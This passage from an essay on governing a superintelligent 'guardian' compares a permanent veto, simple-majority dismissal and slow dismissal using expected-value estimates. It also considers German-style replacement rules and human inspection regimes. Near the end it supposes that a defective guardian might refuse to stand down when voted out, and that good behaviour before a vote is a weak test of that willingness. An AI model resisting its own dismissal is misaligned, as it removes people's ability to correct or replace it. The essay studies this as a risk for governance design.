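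A permanent veto would prevent humanity from ever correcting the guardian. If its builders misjudged its duty and it refused to let doctors eradicate polio, people would have to vaccinate their children forever. The veto would also leave humanity with a master that nobody can contest, which republican political theorists object to even when the master is kind.

If a simple majority could dismiss the guardian, people would lose most of its protection. A rumour or a recession could turn a majority against it, and people might not be able to restore it. If they had stored a copy, dismissal would be reversible until somebody built a rival strong enough to prevent the guardian's return.

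Under a slow procedure, people who discovered a terrible fault in the guardian would have to wait 60 years to remove it, which is longer than many of them would live. A high hurdle also only delays a determined majority, because supporters can keep forcing new votes and a permanent choice needs to win only once. Anyone who believes that no generation may end self-rule will object that a slow procedure still allows it.

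The comparison depends on how likely the guardian is to be defective. Take the next thousand years, and let *d* be the chance that living under the guardian is as harmful as living under D. Let *P* be the chance that people would dismiss a good guardian and then fall into a permanent regime, on average halfway through the period.

- Compared with a permanent veto, slow dismissal saves people 940 years under a defective guardian, so its expected benefit is 940*d*.
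- Its expected cost is 500*P*(1 − *d*), from the years people would spend under a permanent regime after dismissing a good guardian.
- If *d* is 10 per cent, slow dismissal is better as long as *P* is below about 21 per cent. If *d* is 1 per cent, *P* has to be below about 2 per cent.
- If *d* is above about 35 per cent, slow dismissal is better even if people were certain to misuse it.

A simple majority might remove a defective guardian after five years instead of 60. If the chance of a defect, *d*, is 10 per cent, this saves 5.5 years on average. That saving would justify the simpler rule only if the rule raised *P* by less than about 1.2 percentage points, which is hard to believe when one bad vote would be enough. The result would change if a defective guardian did most of its damage in the first few decades.

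All this assumes that a defective guardian would obey a vote to dismiss it. If only half of defective guardians would, the benefit of slow dismissal halves, and if *d* is 10 per cent, *P* would have to be below about 10 per cent. If none would, a permanent veto would be the better rule. Willingness to stand down is therefore the most important part of the design to get right, but good behaviour beforehand is as weak a test of it as it is for an AI ruler on trial.

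### What would replace the guardian

A rule from German law could make dismissal less dangerous. The Bundestag can remove a chancellor by a vote of no confidence only if it elects a successor in the same vote, so parties that agree only in disliking the chancellor can't leave the country without a government. Under a similar rule, people could dismiss the guardian only if they also approved something to take over its most urgent work. In the earlier example, the 30 per cent who wanted D and the 25 per cent who disliked the guardian would have had to agree on a replacement.

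The replacement might be a new guardian, or people might do the work themselves through a ban on superintelligence like the one Miotti wants. Voters could change such a law whenever they liked, but a country could cheat or withdraw, and human inspectors would miss more secret projects than a superintelligence would. If building a rival took no more electrical power than a kettle, inspectors would have almost no chance of finding one. The guardian could reduce this danger before it left by helping people design better ways to detect secret projects.

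People would also need to be able to run the replacement. A comment on *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that keeping human institutions is probably not enough, because they may atrophy. After the first vote to dismiss the guardian, human inspectors could use the long wait between votes to search for rivals on their own, while the guardian told them what they had missed. By the third vote, people would know roughly how many secret projects they would fail to find without the guardian.
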